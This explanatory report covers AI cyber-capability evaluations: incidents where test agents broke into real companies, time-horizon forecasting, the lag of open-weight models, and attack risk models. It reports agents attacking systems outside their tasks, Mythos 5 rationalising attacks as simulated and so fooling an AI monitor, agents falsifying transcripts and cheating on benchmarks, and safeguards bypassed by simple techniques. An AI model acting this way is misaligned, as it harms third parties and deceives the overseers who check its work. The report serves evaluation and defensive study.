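The numerator also depends on the search. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth incident came to light only in August. Anthropic was also looking for serious cases, so its count may leave out attempts that failed early. Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate the success rate. AISI did record failed attempts, and the most serious attempts in its data all failed.

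OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked were 7% of the total if there were 10,000 and less than 1% if there were 90,000. But the agents encouraged one another to join, so the attack is better treated as one event than as 700, and one event is little evidence of how often another would occur. For Meta and Google, the headlines give numbers of victims, which can't be used to calculate a rate.

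Organisations that find no break-ins also need to report how many runs they checked. METR (2026) found no evidence in an initial scan of its own evaluations that agents had hacked third parties, but did not say how many runs it had scanned or how many had internet access. Finding nothing in a few dozen runs would be weak evidence that such break-ins are rare. Organisations that find nothing also have less reason to publish, so a list of disclosures makes break-ins look more common than they are.

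### Disobedience, recklessness or poor isolation

Why a model attacked doesn't matter for judging its capability, because a model that can break into a company by mistake can also do it on request. The reason does matter for judging propensity, meaning what a model does unprompted, and observers disagree about the models' propensity.

Much of the press reported that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", or acted against their instructions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, similarly treats the Hugging Face attack as an early case of dangerous capabilities combined with loss of control. The best evidence for this reading is that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, as Wijk and colleagues found. The reading fits the other incidents less well, because AISI had not told its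 agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to Out-Law, and Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems were in scope.

Woodward and Rogoyski blame the operators. They argue that the models followed instructions to find a way through a computer system, and that talk of rogue AI distracts from the decisions to disable safeguards and rely on weak isolation. They cite similar criticisms that Hannes Cools and Jake Williams made in the press. In an earlier article, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called OpenAI's case more of a containment story than an attacker story. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's case.

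Anthropic initially took a similar view. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original attack and edited what the model could see. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the history of the attack, were much more likely to recognise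 that it came from a real system. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack, and it attacked much less often when given hints that it didn't.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 from simulated versions of their own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

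Poor isolation and recklessness probably both contributed to the break-ins. Anthropic accepts that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But isolation can't explain why models behave differently in the same test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI (2026) also treats the two as separate problems. It says a test environment should prevent harm even if the model misbehaves, and the model should respect limits even if the environment fails.

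Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. Developers benefit when their models look powerful, but AISI has no model to sell, and GitHub, where Mythos 5 submitted its code, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

### Safer tests and less realistic ones

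AISI had given its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its testing, with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and changes to test design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, wants developers to go further and test on machines with no physical connection to the outside.

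An agent without internet access cannot download a tool that the evaluators forgot to provide, read about a flaw published last week or try to trick an employee. Real attackers do all of these, so isolated tests may underestimate what they can do. But isolation also prevents some inflated scores, since an online agent may find a published solution. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI's agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). They did not use it because they expected a check on how they had obtained each flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included that check, so the cheat would have worked.

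Reading the record of each attempt is a safeguard against such errors, but the incidents weakened it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In Anthropic's case, an AI monitor missed the attack because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Evaluators who use AI to check transcripts need records that the agent under test cannot alter, and should compare the agent's explanations with its actions.

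Better isolation makes a model's propensity to attack harder to measure. If a model attacks a simulated network and writes that it is simulated, the evaluator can't be sure that the model would have attacked a real one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested. In AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 often wrote the same thing while attacking real people.

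The new rules also make it harder to compare models over time. If a model tested after October scores lower than one tested before July, it may be less capable, or it may have scored lower only because it had no internet access. AISI could tell which by rerunning an older model under the new conditions.

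## Forecasting by extending measured trends

A government that orders new cyber defences may need a year to put them in place, so it has to estimate what AI agents will be able to do by then. The simplest way is to test a series of models under the same conditions, measure how fast the results are improving, and extend the trend. Percentage scores work poorly for this because they can't rise above 100%. Evaluators therefore often use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In principle, the time horizon has no upper limit.

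### How evaluators measure a time horizon

METR introduced the method for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and other researchers have since applied it to hacking. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators time human experts on each task. METR averages the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where it has no usable timings, it falls back on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the share of such estimates at 29% of METR's 228 tasks.
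2. They run a model several times on every task and record which attempts succeed.
3. They fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.
5. They do the same for other models, plot the horizons against release dates and fit an exponential curve.

The logistic curve in step 3 has this formula:

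ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, in minutes, and *p* is the model's chance of completing it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The constant *α* is the value of those log-odds for a one-minute task, and *β* is how much they fall each time the task doubles in length. Replacing *p* with a chosen success rate *q* and solving for the task length gives the horizon *H*:

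log₂(*H*) = (*α* − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / *β*

A hypothetical model with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.7 has a horizon of 64 minutes at a 50% success rate, because the odds are even, their logarithm is zero, and log₂(*H*) is therefore 4.2/0.7 = 6. At an 80% success rate, the odds are 4 to 1 and the horizon is about 16 minutes. Two reports of this model's horizon could therefore differ fourfold and both be correct if they used different success rates.

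An attacker who can make many attempts may care more about the 10% horizon, which for the same model is over nine hours. But retrying helps less than that figure suggests, because failures cluster on particular tasks, as they did on SRE-Bench. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

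Step 5 uses a simpler formula:

*H*(*m*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*m* / *D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *m* the number of months since then, and *D* the doubling time in months. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and its slope gives *D*.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The human times are for someone new to the job, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the system. This makes horizons a poor guide to office work, but a newcomer's time suits hacking fairly well, because an intruder is usually new to the network too.

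### Estimates for hacking and software

AISI measures the horizon at an 80% success rate on its own isolated hacking tasks. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April, the horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above both trends.

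The worked example starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, whose horizon AISI put at 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it reaches 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after one year and about two hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two. The faster forecast is therefore about twice the slower one after one year and more than four times the slower one after two.

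Mythos Preview came out little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5, when the faster trend line had reached only about 40 minutes. It solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. At the faster rate, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours should have taken 23 months. AISI ranks Sonnet 4.5 somewhat below the best cyber models, so the trend line for the best models was a little higher, but Mythos Preview was far above that line too.

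AISI had tested its estimate by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model had created the trend before Mythos Preview, but the test could not show whether the next model would follow that trend.

Lyptus Research measured 50% horizons on 291 hacking tasks, for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to the best models of early 2026. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, with horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

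Those figures depend heavily on the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two million tokens to ten million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress if capability doubles every 5.7 months. An attacker who spends more on tokens could therefore use last year's model to match a newer model running on a small budget.

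AISI capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens per task, and it has found that recent models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do. If that finding holds, the cap lowers both measured capability and its measured growth rate, and the true doubling time for a well-funded attacker is shorter than 4.7 months.

Estimates of time horizons can differ widely between studies. An earlier study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), found that horizons were doubling about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 could do six-minute tasks half the time. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives a horizon of about 18 minutes. Lyptus found about three hours, ten times as long, although the two studies' doubling times differed by less than a month.

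Peters acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that each model had only one attempt at each task. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters also agreed that relying on solving times from hacking competitions to estimate how long tasks take people may have made the horizons much too low. Competitors race each other, and the fastest team is quicker than an ordinary professional, so difficult tasks look short.

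Such errors often do not change the doubling time. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several treatments of the human times in METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, whereas a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had timed stronger experts on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

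Nguyen and Fithian raise the deeper problem that a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. In METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a small gain in skill can sharply increase a model's horizon in this range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason to distrust any doubling time based mostly on short tasks.

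METR's newest estimate, from November 2026, covers software and AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a revised set of tasks, some far longer than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

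| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | 16 minutes grows in a year to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 37 minutes |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 45 minutes |
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | Software | 7 months | 53 minutes |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 69 minutes |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | 5 months | 84 minutes |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 94 minutes |
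| METR, November 2026 | Software | 3.6 months | 161 minutes |

### When models outgrow the tasks

Evaluators can locate the drop in the logistic curve only if the model fails some tasks. If it solves short tasks and fails long ones, the curve has to fall somewhere in between, and evaluators can see roughly where. If it solves every task, a curve that starts to fall just beyond the longest task fits the results as well as one that starts to fall at tasks a hundred times longer.

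AISI reached this point in spring 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and without the token cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. The cap makes models fail more often, so AISI can still estimate horizons, but the estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have no useful upper limit.

The lower limit is also uncertain, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them. If the six were a random sample of such tasks, solving all of them would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 54% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level. Solving all six therefore can't establish an 80% horizon of eight hours or rule out one of several days.

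METR ran into the same difficulty with software. From May 2026, its page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR could say little more about Mythos Preview's horizon than that it was at least 16 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to place because it often cheated. METR (2026) found that the measurement depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated the cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference equals about 16 months of progress.

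Longer tasks fix the problem for a while, but the expert time needed to measure them grows as fast as the horizon. If METR had four experts attempt each of 20 tasks lasting one working week, that would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later, and timing them would take 32,000 hours. A contributor to the discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat* expects that the original method will at some point stop being worthwhile, and suggests having AI judges estimate how long tasks would take people. The contributor also points out that most work longer than 16 hours does not come in self-contained pieces.

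### Why a fitted trend is not a forecast

AISI describes its exponential curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The curve summarises how past models performed. Using it as a forecast requires assuming that whatever drove the improvement will continue at the same pace, and nothing in the calculation represents those causes. Evaluators use release dates only to plot the horizons after calculating them.

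The trend depends partly on what developers choose to train for. The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's tasks in an important range of lengths were mostly hacking puzzles and machine-learning work, and that OpenAI had openly targeted both. The range had only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more raised a model's horizon considerably. If developers put less effort into hacking, perhaps because of the risks, the trend could slow even while AI overall kept improving. It could also speed up if a developer that had neglected hacking began to train for it.

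Extrapolation has worked poorly since late 2025. After three months, new data nearly halved AISI's 8-month estimate to 4.7 months, and about two months later Mythos Preview exceeded the revised trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar miss. In January 2026, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks after the forecast, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

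Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were compatible with almost no improvement over the previous model. Even so, the forecast looks too low in hindsight. Cotra had given a range of 15 to 40 hours, with a 20% chance that the result would fall below it and a 20% chance that it would fall above. By November, METR's revised tests put GPT-6 Astra near the top of that range.

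These three misses were all in the same direction, but they come from the same few months and partly from the same models, so they are closer to one independent observation than to three. That makes them weak evidence for raising every extrapolation by a fixed amount.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR compared a straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbola, which rises even faster, and found that the exponential best fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. METR explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. This is a sound reason not to fit one, but it also means that if growth is going to level off, the data may show little sign of it beforehand.

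Test scores may also rise faster than the ability to attack. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration on several measures when reasoning models appeared. It cautions that programming and mathematics are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers, and that other work may not have sped up as much. Most hacking tests also have answers that a computer can check.

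METR's November tests support the caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A real intruder also has to use judgement, for example to decide which of a company's files are worth stealing or whether a quiet network means nobody is watching. A doubling time measured on puzzles is weak evidence of how fast agents are improving at such judgement, and Irregular's nearly unchanged scores for evasion suggest that agents are improving much more slowly at some parts of an attack than at others.

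A cautious forecaster might use several doubling times instead of one. Starting from 16 minutes, the rates in the table give forecasts between 37 minutes and 2 hours 41 minutes after a year. Even that range would have been too low for Mythos Preview, which was solving eight-hour tasks after half a year. For planning defences, it is safer to treat these trends as a minimum. The best models will probably be able to do considerably more in a year, so a good plan has to work even if they can.

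### The lag of open-weight models

Forecasters can also estimate how soon an existing ability will be available to everyone. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by *L* months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed one in about *L* months. This is easier than extending a time-horizon trend because it doesn't require predicting what the leading developers will achieve next.

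AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 isolated tasks. On the simulated network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

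AISI gave less weight to the network result because it came from few ranges. It also warned that its findings did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. A lag measured during steady progress may not hold after a sudden advance, particularly if other developers do not know the method behind it.

In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, provided an early test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its underlying success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released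 the weights.

How far Kimi K3 lagged behind closed models depends on the test. It completed an average of 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, released in February, completed with the same token limit. This suggests a lag of about five months. On the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the program in 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20. Because the open model had not caught up on that ability, the evaluators could not yet calculate its lag.

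An open model with this ability appeared within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic five months after it announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Z.ai's next model could also build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and had justified its restricted release of Mythos Preview partly by the need for a head start.

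Epoch AI, which does not sell AI models, estimates a slightly longer lag than AISI does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of cyber tests. Part of the difference may arise because AISI counts from one release date to another, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best" open model with closed ones from 6 to 7 months ago. Under the second method, the lag grows by a month for every month without a better open model, then drops when one is released.

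In the newest case, AISI had found by early December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on harder simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June. Its lag was therefore about six months at most. Unlike the doubling times, the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months has held up through one of the largest jumps AISI has measured.

That record covers only a few models, and a lag on one test may not apply to another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimated lag of about three months for AI in general in October 2025. A few weeks later, METR tested an earlier Kimi model, K2. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* notes that its 50% horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then more than eight months old. Someone relying on the three-month figure would have greatly overestimated Kimi K2's ability on long tasks.

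The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier horizon doubles every *D* months, it is 2^(*L* / *D*) times as long as the horizon of a model *L* months behind. For a six-month lag, this ratio is 1.7 if the horizon doubles every 8 months and 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Faster doubling would therefore give defenders with access to the best closed models a larger advantage, but no more time to use it.

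Developers decide whether and when to release weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. A longer delay, or a government ban on such releases, would break the pattern even if developers could still build the same models.

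An ability may become much cheaper to use once an open model has it. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, though AISI used other providers for the open models. A criminal who could not make money at the first price might do so at the second, so a forecast based on ability alone may underestimate how much attacks will increase.

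The lag gives defenders a rough deadline, though it does not predict how many people will use an open model to attack or whether they will succeed. There is evidence that the deadline is real. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. In the data that Lohn and Jackson used, owners took about 100 days to patch half of the affected machines. A flaw found and fixed on the first day of a four-month lag would therefore still be open on nearly half of them when open models caught up.

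OpenAI was reporting scores for GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, and the model later solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every run it completed. If open-weight models continue to lag by 4 to 7 months, one that can do the same should appear between January and April 2027.

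## Forecasting with expert judgement and risk models

Even if an open-weight model that can take over Zero Energy does appear by April 2027, nobody could predict from this alone how many companies criminals would break into that year. Losses also depend on how many people attack, how often they try, how good the defences are and what each break-in costs the victim, and a capability trend measures none of these. For example, a model that writes exploits twice as well would greatly help a gang that depends on unpatched servers but make little difference to one that gets in with stolen passwords.

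Risk models are meant to bridge this gap by describing a path from a capability to a loss and estimating each part of it. These models are at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 specialists and leaders in industry and government, and lists frameworks that connect AI capabilities to real security outcomes among the things the field still has to develop.

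### Finding the expensive stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that sophisticated attacks have been rare partly because some stages take scarce experts a long time. On this view, AI is most dangerous where it greatly reduces the time or expertise those stages require.

The study chose seven typical attack chains based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on databases of past incidents. The chains are phishing, malware, zero-day attacks, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, and two kinds of attack on web applications. The 12,000 records show what attackers tried to do with AI, but not how much it helped them.

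Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten of Google's offensive security specialists studied 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, they estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat it without AI, and what the equipment would cost. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

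| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI can save by improving a single stage. If a stage accounts for a share *s* of the cost and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the whole attack costs 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* times as much as before. Even if weaponisation became free, the average attack would cost 64% as much, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Free installation would save only 3%. Bottleneck analysis therefore predicts that AI will have a modest effect if it is good at one stage, and that the next most expensive stage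 will then limit attackers. A large fall in cost would require AI that can do nearly every stage.

AI developers have taken up the idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for the steps that hold attackers back and concentrate safeguards there. OpenAI's "High" category of cyber risk depends partly on whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks.

The predictions could fail if attackers switch to a different kind of attack whose stages AI has made cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their 13 cases for exceptional impact, so the cost shares may not apply to the cheap, repetitive attacks that small firms face. The main limit on attackers may be fear of arrest or the difficulty of laundering a ransom, rather than labour. The averages are also sensitive to outliers. SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

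AI's strengths can also change faster than defenders can respond. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that evaluators were paying too little attention to evasion, where AI showed significant potential. In Irregular's 2026 tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploitation than at evasion. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a defender who had planned around the 2025 Gemini scores would have underestimated how quickly AI would make exploitation easier. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their analysis.

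### From factors to a loss

Bottleneck analysis can help defenders set priorities, but it doesn't produce an estimate of damage. The research organisation SaferAI has tried to produce one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each uses the same basic formula:

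yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

In an invented example, 200 gangs without AI each attack 50 small firms a year. Each attack has a 2% chance of success, and a successful one costs the victim $100,000. Experts then give their best guesses of what these figures would be if the gangs used a particular AI model.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
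|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 |
| Yearly loss | $20 million | $108 million | 5.4 |

The loss rises more than fivefold, although no factor more than doubles, because the factors are multiplied together. The chance of success is also a product, since an attack has to get through every stage. If four stages have chances of 20%, 50%, 40% and 50%, the overall chance is 2%. Raising only the first to 30% raises the overall chance to 3%.

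Uncertainty multiplies too. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each multiplier is within a factor of two of their best guess. If their four errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. The 90% range for the loss is then a factor of four either way, from $27 million to $432 million. If the experts make the same error on every factor, perhaps because they all misjudge how useful AI is to criminals, nothing cancels. The range is then a factor of 16 either way, from about $7 million to $1.7 billion. In general, for *n* factors that are each uncertain by a factor *f*, the total is uncertain by *f*^√*n* if the errors are independent and by *f*^*n* if they are identical. (This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

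The average loss also depends on whether the errors are independent or identical, because an error on the high side adds more dollars than an equally likely error on the low side removes. The middle estimate is $108 million in both cases, but the average is about $154 million with independent errors and $447 million with identical ones. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would understate the average loss by about two thirds, even if every best guess were right.

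### Where the estimates come from

Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and specialists' advice. No data directly link benchmark scores to crime, so they estimate how AI changes each factor through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates (unrelated to eliciting a model's best performance). They ask specialists what value a factor would take if a given task from Cybench or BountyBench were the hardest that the attackers' AI could solve.

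For each factor, the experts give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their reasons and answer again. A computer draws one value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times with different experts. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses instead of one number.

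The process is slow. One scenario, in which criminals hold small firms to ransom, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. They fell for espionage by top state groups and for ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues suspect these falls are partly an artefact. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, and so left out some of the rare, very large losses. If most attacks cost $1 million and a few cost $20 million, leaving out the few lowers the average even if AI has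 changed nothing.

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts judged, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on the chances of success, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and the choice between them can affect the risk estimate more than any benchmark result does.

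The benchmarks also limit how far ahead the risk models can forecast. SaferAI's scale ends with an AI that solves the hardest selected tasks, so two AIs that both solve them get the same risk estimate, even if only one can take over a network like Zero Energy.

### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody has yet scored a forecast from SaferAI's models, but people have scored simpler forecasts of benchmarks and events. In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several test scores for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results.

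People's forecasts can be compared with a statistical extrapolation from the same period. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. They extrapolated the best models' ratings to January 2026 and converted them into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve. They made one forecast for a simple scaffold and, where they had the data, another for the best public scaffolds. The table gives the second forecast where there is one and the first otherwise.

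| Benchmark | Score at the time | Survey median | Statistical forecast | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 (simple scaffold) | 1.13 |

Both methods underestimated progress in hacking. The survey's median was 20 points too low. The statistical forecast was 16 points too low, or 27 with the simple scaffold. Eight forecasters in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected 70.3%, which was closer but still too low. Both methods slightly overestimated progress in software repair, so the forecasters were not too cautious about AI in general.

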